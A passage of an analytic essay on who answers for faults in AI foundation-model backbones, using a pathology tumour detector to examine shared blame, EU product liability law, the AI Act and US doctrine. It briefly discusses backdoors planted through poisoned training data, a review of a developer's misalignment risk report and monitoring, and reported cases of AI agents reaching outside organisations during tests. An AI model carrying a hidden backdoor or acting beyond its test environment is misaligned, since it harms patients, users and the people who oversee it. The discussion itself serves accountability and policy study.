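The case is stronger when many products use the same backbone. Suppose a fault causes one extra missed tumour per 10,000 slides, and 100 hospitals each read 5,000 slides a year with different products built on that backbone. Each hospital can expect one extra miss every two years, which it would hardly notice among its ordinary errors, but the hospitals together can expect 50 a year. Someone has to combine their reports to see the pattern, and the upstream developer is the only supplier all the products share.

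A second opinion may not help either if the other hospital's product uses the same backbone, because it may miss the same tumour. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, call this "homogenization" and warn that it spreads a single weakness through many products.

Many backbones learn from data that outsiders cannot examine, but some learn from public slides. Even a developer who has the data may not know about the fault. A backbone that records which scanner made a slide would be useful in a product that checks scanner quality, but the same property is a fault in a cancer detector that the upstream developer may never have heard of.

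The premise about correction is too optimistic. A corrected backbone produces different representations, so all 100 companies would have to retest their heads and probably retrain them. The developer also can't recall a file that companies have already downloaded, so products that don't update will keep the fault.

As for the last premise, the party that can most easily find a fault is sometimes downstream. The hospital is best placed to notice that the detector fails on its own scanner. Unlimited responsibility might also discourage developers from releasing weights, which would leave companies with less to examine. These objections suggest that a developer should answer for its data, training and warnings, but not for every result of using the backbone. They don't excuse a developer that hides a fault or ignores reports of one.

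### Holding the downstream developer responsible

The company, not the upstream developer, selected this backbone, decided to use it to detect cancer, and called the product interpretable. The company is also the first party to have both the backbone and the head, so it can test them together before any patient depends on the result, even if it doesn't understand the backbone.

The company may have had limited freedom in choosing a backbone. In their study of redress, Hopkins and colleagues point to the small number of suppliers, the high cost of switching and contract terms that customers can't negotiate. A different choice might not have helped, because all ten pathology backbones that de Jong and colleagues tested encoded which hospital an image came from.

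The company's choice of use is a better reason to hold it responsible, since it knew what a missed tumour could mean. But choosing a use doesn't let the company find every fault that matters for that use. For example, its tests can't measure the effect of a scanner that is missing from its data.

Cobbe and colleagues also object to rules that make downstream firms answer for how someone else designed and trained a model. They argue that downstream firms can't comply with such rules and may pretend that they can, while the firm that controlled the design escapes responsibility.

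None of this excuses the company's description of its product. It chose the word "interpretable" freely, and it knew it had read the head's weights but never examined the backbone. The same is true of a company that calls its assistant "safe" because of a probe it tested before adding an adapter. Both companies should answer for their claims even when they aren't to blame for the underlying fault.

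### Sharing responsibility by contribution

Each party could instead answer for what it could know, control and prevent. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, propose something similar for regulated industries. They would allocate responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The regulated organisation using the AI would remain primarily responsible. Microsoft, a major supplier of AI services, helped fund their research.

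The argument is that if blame ordinarily requires knowledge and control, and a supply chain divides both among several organisations, then blame should be divided the same way. This avoids blaming the company for secrets in the training data, or the upstream developer for a use it never heard of.

A rule that holds firms responsible only for what they know about a backbone gives them a reason not to examine it. The rule therefore has to cover what a firm could have discovered with reasonable effort.

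Responsibility is harder to divide when the backbone and the head cause a fault together. Suppose the detector misses 2% of tumours as long as the backbone is unbiased or the company trains the head on slides from many scanners. If the backbone is biased and the slides all come from one scanner, the detector misses 10%. Either party could have prevented the whole eight-point increase, so assigning half of it to each would be arbitrary.

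Shares of blame, unlike shares of compensation, don't have to add up to 100%. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two assassins who independently shoot a mayor, when either bullet would have been enough to kill. Each is fully responsible for the death. But people often hold one party less responsible once they have found another to blame, which helps explain why developers are tempted to blame each other.

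It may also be impossible to tell from the product's behaviour who contributed what. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins and colleagues note that different combinations of upstream and downstream models can produce identical results. They compare such a system to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, which stay the same when taken apart.

Sharing responsibility also means that the patient may have to deal with several organisations. The study of redress distinguishes recourse (stopping a harm), repair (correcting it), reparation (compensating for it) and prevention. For the missed tumour, the hospital could stop using the detector, the company could retrain the head, and the upstream developer could warn its other customers. Hopkins and colleagues warn that an injured person may go from one support desk to the next without getting any of these remedies.

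Naming one responsible organisation in advance would solve this without settling who is to blame, much as Thompson suggests for governments. In the example, it should probably be the company, because the hospital bought the product from it and the upstream developer may not know the hospital exists. The company would respond first and could then demand information or money from the upstream developer.

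### Four test cases

Suppose the upstream developer discovered the problem with blue tints before release and left it out of the documentation. The developer knew about the bias, had control over the backbone, and could have warned every customer with one sentence, so a rule that blames only the company would be wrong here. But the company may also be to blame. Scanner effects are familiar in pathology, so testing on only one scanner was careless whatever the documentation left out. The company would have a good excuse if the bias were one that no competent developer would have looked for.

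Suppose an outsider plants a backdoor by putting altered images on websites where the upstream developer gathers training data, and the backbone learns the trigger. The outsider is to blame for the attack, but the developer can't excuse itself just by saying that it didn't foresee this particular attack, because researchers have described many similar ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about the law on AI agents, where a harm can be foreseeable in kind even if nobody could predict exactly how it would happen.

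If the developer took the precautions that competent developers take, and the company ran the available backdoor scans, perhaps only the outsider deserves blame, and nobody may ever find that person. The developer and the company are still accountable, because the developer can withdraw the file and notify its customers, and the company can suspend the product and warn its hospitals. A rule that allocates only blame would leave out these duties.

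Suppose the documentation says that nobody has tested the backbone on frozen sections, which are slides prepared quickly during operations. The company sells the detector for frozen sections anyway, and it fails. This is the clearest case for downstream responsibility because the company knew about the risk and accepted it. If the company passed the warning on and the hospital ignored it, the same reasoning applies to the hospital.

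A very broad warning changes the answer. A developer might train a backbone entirely on pathology slides and then warn against any medical use, so the company can't learn from the warning which uses are dangerous. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that disclaim accountability for what happens through their services while keeping the right to change or withdraw them at will. A developer that knows its customers ignore a warning and could cut off their access also has a weaker excuse than one that released a file it can't recall.

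Suppose someone uploads an open backbone under a pseudonym and later deletes the account. The uploader may deserve blame for a fault, but nobody can find them to make them explain it, correct it or pay for it. The company has to do so instead, which seems fair if it knew when it downloaded the file that there was nobody to ask. It could have chosen another backbone, tested this one more thoroughly or told hospitals that its origin was unknown. If a well-known maker went out of business after the product's release, the company had less reason to expect the problem.

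The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers focus on how developers release AI systems to the public. This might give the hosting site some responsibility, such as recording who uploaded a file. Making companies answer for backbones of unknown origin would give them a reason to prefer the largest suppliers, and more products would then share the same faults.

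### What each party can examine

These judgments depend on what each party could have found out, and therefore on which examinations are practical. The upstream developer can document where its data came from, which tests it ran and which faults it found. If the data are private, the company and the hospital can't check whether this account is complete.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal called reviewability, under which organisations would keep relevant records throughout the process, starting with why they wanted the system and whom it might affect. Such records could show who knew about a fault and when, which an explanation of the model can't. But their usefulness depends on what the people who fill them in know. One engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed struggled with a questionnaire about data storage because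 only the IT staff knew the answers.

A digital signature on the backbone file is easier to check but shows much less. A valid signature shows that someone with the developer's secret key signed exactly this file, which helps settle later disputes about which version the company used. It doesn't show how the backbone behaves. If an outsider plants a backdoor through the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign the compromised file, and the signature will be valid. The person with the pseudonym could also sign files, which would link the files to one key but not to a name.

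If the company has the backbone's weights, it can look for simple backdoors, check what information about scanners the representations contain, and see whether an error disappears with another backbone. A company that skips these tests has a weaker claim that it couldn't have known about a flaw. If it has only API access, it can't run most of them. The hospital usually can't examine the parts, but it can run the finished product on its own past cases.

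Outside reviewers can sometimes see more than any customer. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims it didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

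Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who builds on Anthropic's models can't see those examples. They can learn from METR's review that the public evidence was too favourable, but they have to trust METR's judgment about how much this matters.

Reviewers of this kind can publish criticism, but they can't order a developer to withdraw a model. They are also unlikely to review most backbones, since a group that trains a pathology backbone for $800 can hardly host a team of assessors. A review of the upstream developer's model doesn't cover what customers build with it, so the company would have to arrange a separate review of the hospital assistant's backbone, adapter and probe together.

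## Liability for a defective backbone in law

Suppose the company starts selling the tumour detector in Germany in January 2027. Because of a scanner's blue tint, the detector misses a patient's tumour, and treatment starts a year late. The patient's best chance of compensation is probably a claim under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so the patient has to show that the detector was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

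### One claim against two makers

Under Article 4 of the Directive, software is a product and anything integrated into a product is a component. The recitals, which introduce and explain the articles, add that AI providers count as manufacturers. The company is therefore the manufacturer of the detector, and the upstream developer is that of a component. The developer might object that a file of weights is only information, which the recitals exclude from products, along with e-books and bare source code. This argument looks weak because the backbone runs as part of the detector, but the Directive doesn't mention model weights.

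Under Article 8, the company is liable for harm from a defective component that it integrated, so it can't defend itself by blaming the backbone. The upstream developer is liable too if the backbone is defective and made the detector defective. Under Article 12, their liability is joint and several, so the patient can recover the full amount from either. If the company pays, it can try to recover a share from the developer under national law.

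Licence terms don't change the patient's position, because Article 15 forbids firms to limit their liability to an injured person by contract. But licence terms can affect who finally pays. If the upstream developer is a small enterprise, the company can agree in advance not to recover anything from it. A start-up that makes backbones could therefore leave the final cost with its customers, although the patient could still sue the start-up directly.

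The patient also has a claim if the backbone came from someone who used a pseudonym and disappeared, because the company remains liable for the whole detector. If the company is also insolvent, the Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes but doesn't require them to.

The hospital usually isn't a manufacturer, so a claim against it would rest on national rules such as negligence. But Article 4 also treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and the recitals include products made for publicly funded services. A hospital that trained its own head on a downloaded backbone could therefore be liable as a manufacturer for defects in the backbone, even if it had never examined that network.

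### When a backbone is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how the maker presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it. No detector finds every tumour, so a single miss doesn't prove a defect. A detector that misses 2% of tumours might be safe enough, but one that misses 10% on a common make of scanner probably isn't.

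It is harder to say whether the backbone itself is defective. Pathology backbones commonly encode where a slide came from, and some products can use that information, which weighs against calling it a defect. But a developer that releases a backbone for pathology can foresee that companies will use it for diagnosis on many scanners.

A backdoor is a clearer case, because the recitals treat a cybersecurity vulnerability as a possible defect. Under Article 13, a court cannot reduce a manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party contributed to the harm. The company would therefore owe the patient full compensation even if an outsider had planted the backdoor in the upstream developer's training data.

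Article 7 requires the court to consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed at that purpose. This rule seems to fit a probe that a company sells as a safeguard against dangerous answers. If the company's own adapter makes the probe miss requests for such answers, an earlier test on the unmodified model would be a poor defence.

Under the recitals, a court may also treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. It isn't clear whether products with identical copies of a backbone file but different heads count as one series. If they do, a ruling against one might help people harmed by the others.

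### What the patient has to prove

Article 10 requires the patient to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. The patient has none of the technical records, so Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. The court can require the company to present this evidence in an understandable form, and it can also protect trade secrets.

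The company only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, which doesn't include the slides used to train the backbone. The Directive leaves it to national law whether third parties must disclose evidence. The patient therefore has a reason to sue the upstream developer as well, since as a defendant, the developer would have to disclose its own evidence.

A court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence that it has to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it if the patient shows that it is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

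The patient's difficulty is in proving how the backbone responds to the tint, which the head's weights don't show. This difficulty remains even if the company replies that its detector isn't complex because only three of those weights are nonzero.

The Directive doesn't define "likely" with a number, but error rates can help. Suppose the detector misses 10% of tumours on slides with the tint and would miss 2% of the same tumours without it. If the tint only adds misses, it causes eight of every ten misses, so there is an 80% chance that it caused this patient's. If the tint raised the rate only from 2% to 3%, the chance would be one in three, and the patient would need other evidence.

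The defendants can rebut any of these presumptions. In this case, they could not tell from the head's weights whether the tint caused the detector to miss the tumour, but they could rescan the patient's original slide on a scanner without the tint. If the detector still missed the tumour, the tint probably wasn't the cause.

### The defences that matter for a backbone

Under Article 11, a component's maker isn't liable if it proves that the product's design or the product maker's instructions caused the product's defect. The defence is strong if the upstream developer warned that nobody had tested the backbone on frozen sections and the company sold the detector for them anyway. It is weak if the backbone has a backdoor, because an honestly trained head only passes the backdoor on.

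The blue tint is harder to classify, because the failure may need both a biased backbone and a head trained on slides from one scanner. The Directive doesn't specify how to treat a defect with both causes. The developer would blame the company's choice of slides, but it has to prove that defence, so it would probably remain liable if the court couldn't separate the two causes.

A different defence protects firms that change someone else's product. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. It isn't liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part that the modification didn't affect. The company probably can't use this defence for the tumour detector, because it sells the whole detector, including its components, as its own product.

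The defence would suit a reseller that bought the detector, retrained its head for another kind of tissue and sold the result. If the harm came from a backdoor in the backbone, the reseller could show that it had never changed the backbone. This would be very difficult after full fine-tuning, because any of the weights may have changed. If the reseller had added an adapter, it would have to show that the failure remained with the adapter switched off.

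Any of these firms also has a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the firm itself knew. The defence should fail for the blue tint, since researchers have published evidence that backbones record such differences. The company's lack of access to the training slides probably wouldn't help either, because the defence depends on the state of scientific knowledge.

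To use the defence for a backdoor, the company would have to show that no available method could have found it. The theorem on undetectable backdoors doesn't prove this for a vision transformer whose weights the company has. If an ordinary scan such as DECREE would have found the backdoor, the defence fails.

The relevant period can also extend beyond the sale. A manufacturer that can still update its software keeps control of the product, and the Article 11 defence depends on what could have been discovered while it has that control. A backdoor scanner published in 2029 could therefore weaken the defence for a detector sold in 2027. While it has control, the manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

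Member states can restrict this defence. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of national plans, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. Someone harmed by an undiscoverable backdoor could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

### Backbones and harms outside the Directive

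Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university releases a backbone this way, the patient can't claim against the university. According to the recitals, the company can still be liable for the backbone's defects once it has built the backbone into a commercial product. The company then has nobody upstream to share that liability under the Directive.

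Being free of charge does not by itself qualify a backbone for the exclusion, because a free product can still be supplied commercially. In the blog post *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), a developer about to release an app, suspects that a free tool on a company's website would not qualify. By the same reasoning, a firm that gives away one backbone to attract buyers for a larger one might be liable for the free version.

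Open weights may not be enough either. The recitals describe software with openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. A backbone whose licence forbids commercial use doesn't seem to fit this description, and it is unclear whether one fits if its weights are released without the training code or data. A university that shares such a backbone only for research could still argue that it never placed a product on the market.

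Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The Directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, and only individuals can claim, so the hospital can't recover the cost of rereading thousands of slides.

The limit is especially important for inherited bias. If the detector misses more tumours in one ethnic group, each patient whose health suffers can claim for the injury. But if a hiring tool built on a biased language model rejects a qualified woman because of her gender, she has no claim under the Directive. Under the recitals, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves. She would have to rely on other law, such as rules against discrimination, without the Directive's presumptions.

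The patient has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and the liable firm. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Where the Directive has become national law

The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive covered products from before 9 December, so neither covered products released on that day. The EU corrected this in May 2026. A detector that reached the market in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, and Januschewsky notes that it was disputed whether those rules covered software.

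Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will probably be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage, and five with no known progress.

Germany has since finished transposing the Directive. Its parliament passed the law in October, and the new rules apply there from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria published a draft in October but had no government bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Courts generally can't apply a directive directly against a private company, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law, which the courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

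National laws may also differ in how easily a patient can use the presumptions. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals set a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties". The Directive doesn't expressly permit this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

### What the AI Act requires suppliers to share

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm and doesn't itself compensate patients. It can still help them in court, because a breach of a mandatory safety rule can lead the court to presume that the product is defective. Most of the relevant duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system. We assume that the tumour detector is high-risk, so these duties fall on the company as its provider.

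Other organisations can also become providers under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments. They do so if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify it, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, the hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system if it started using the company's chat assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

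The company would then stop being the provider of that system, but it would have to help the hospital. The amended article requires it to provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. This would help when nobody has tested a probe together with its adapter. But the disclosure duty covers only known problems, so a firm that has run few tests has little to disclose.

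The company can avoid the AI Act's duty to share information by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Such a disclaimer can't remove liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive.

These rules on changes of provider concern complete AI systems. A downloaded backbone is a model, so a different paragraph applies to it. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. A pathology company with such an agreement might learn which scanners supplied the training slides, or get help testing for backdoors.

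The requirement doesn't apply to suppliers that make components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exemption excludes general-purpose AI models, so the supplier of an open language model still needs an agreement. The supplier of an open pathology backbone needs one only if the backbone counts as general-purpose.

### Is a medical backbone general-purpose?

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A pathology backbone can support tumour detection, cell classification and the prediction of gene mutations. The Act's recitals suggest that models with at least a billion parameters, trained without labels on large amounts of data, show significant generality. The pathology backbone UNI2 has 681 million parameters, but some others have more than a billion.

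Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which don't bind the courts, a specialised medical backbone is probably not a general-purpose model. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A pathology backbone produces only vectors, and its training may also fall short of the threshold. Midnight, for example, was trained for 14 days on 32 processors. If each processor performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total would be about 4 × 10²².

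The company's supplier has to agree to share information about an open language model, but probably not about an open pathology backbone, even though a fault in the backbone could cause a tumour to be missed. The Product Liability Directive has different rules about who is covered, so an upstream developer can be covered by one law but not the other.

| How the company got the backbone | Can the patient claim against its maker if it is defective? | Does the AI Act require a written agreement? |
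|---|---|---|
| A university gives away a pathology backbone under an open-source licence, outside any commercial activity | No | Probably not |
| A firm gives away a pathology backbone under an open-source licence to promote its paid products | Probably | Probably not |
| A firm sells access to a private pathology backbone | Yes | Yes |
| A firm gives away a language model under an open-source licence to promote its paid products | Probably | Yes |

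The company is very unlikely to become the provider of a general-purpose model by training a head or adapter. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modification would have to take more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. If that amount is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Training a head with 1,537 parameters on 3,000 tiles for 100 passes takes about three billion calculations. Training an adapter for a model with seven billion parameters on 2.5 million tokens takes about 10¹⁷, roughly 1/300,000 of the 3.3 × 10²² threshold.

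The duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to have a written agreement, don't apply yet. The same amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. A patient harmed in 2027 could therefore use the new liability rules, but couldn't argue that the company had broken the AI Act by failing to get an agreement.

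### Component makers in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which sets out the component parts doctrine in section 5. The seller of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm. The seller of a sound component is also liable if the seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. A broader rule would require sellers to scrutinise products they had no part in designing.

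A developer that only posts a pathology backbone for download doesn't participate in the detector's design, so the patient would have to show that the backbone itself was defective. This is easier to show for a backdoor than for a tendency to record which scanner produced an image. If the developer's engineers had helped the company choose layers and train the head, the developer might be liable even if the backbone was sound. The EU Directive has no equivalent rule about participation in design, and it makes a component's maker liable only if the component is defective.

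A federal court in Florida has applied the doctrine to a model supplier, but only at an early stage. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager who died by suicide after using the Character.AI chatbot app. In May 2025 the judge allowed a claim against Google as a component maker to proceed, because the complaint alleged Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The judge had to assume the allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case didn't establish whether Google was liable. The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, though US law remains unsettled on whether software can be treated this way.

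### The dispute over an EU law on AI liability

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI under national fault-based rules, which can cover losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. The EU therefore has no general liability law specific to AI.

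On 22 October 2026 members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive such rules. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal a big mistake, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens argued that if a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", and wanted a law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI Act amendments, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act and needs less regulation.

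*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, describes the concerns of several members of Parliament. They point to recent incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations during tests, and argue that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected from such experiments.

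The incidents during testing are a better example for a new law than the phone charger, because the Product Liability Directive already covers AI that injures people or damages their property. The Directive gives little help to a company whose servers an AI agent breaks into, because the company isn't a person with an injury and a model still in testing may not have reached the market.

Kokalari's reply doesn't answer this point, because the AI Act mainly regulates firms and doesn't create a general right to compensation. A better argument for waiting is that no court has yet applied the new product liability rules, and Nicolas expects their practical effect to become clear only with the first rulings. But those rulings can't extend the Directive to discrimination on its own, so the woman rejected by the biased hiring tool would still have to rely on other law.
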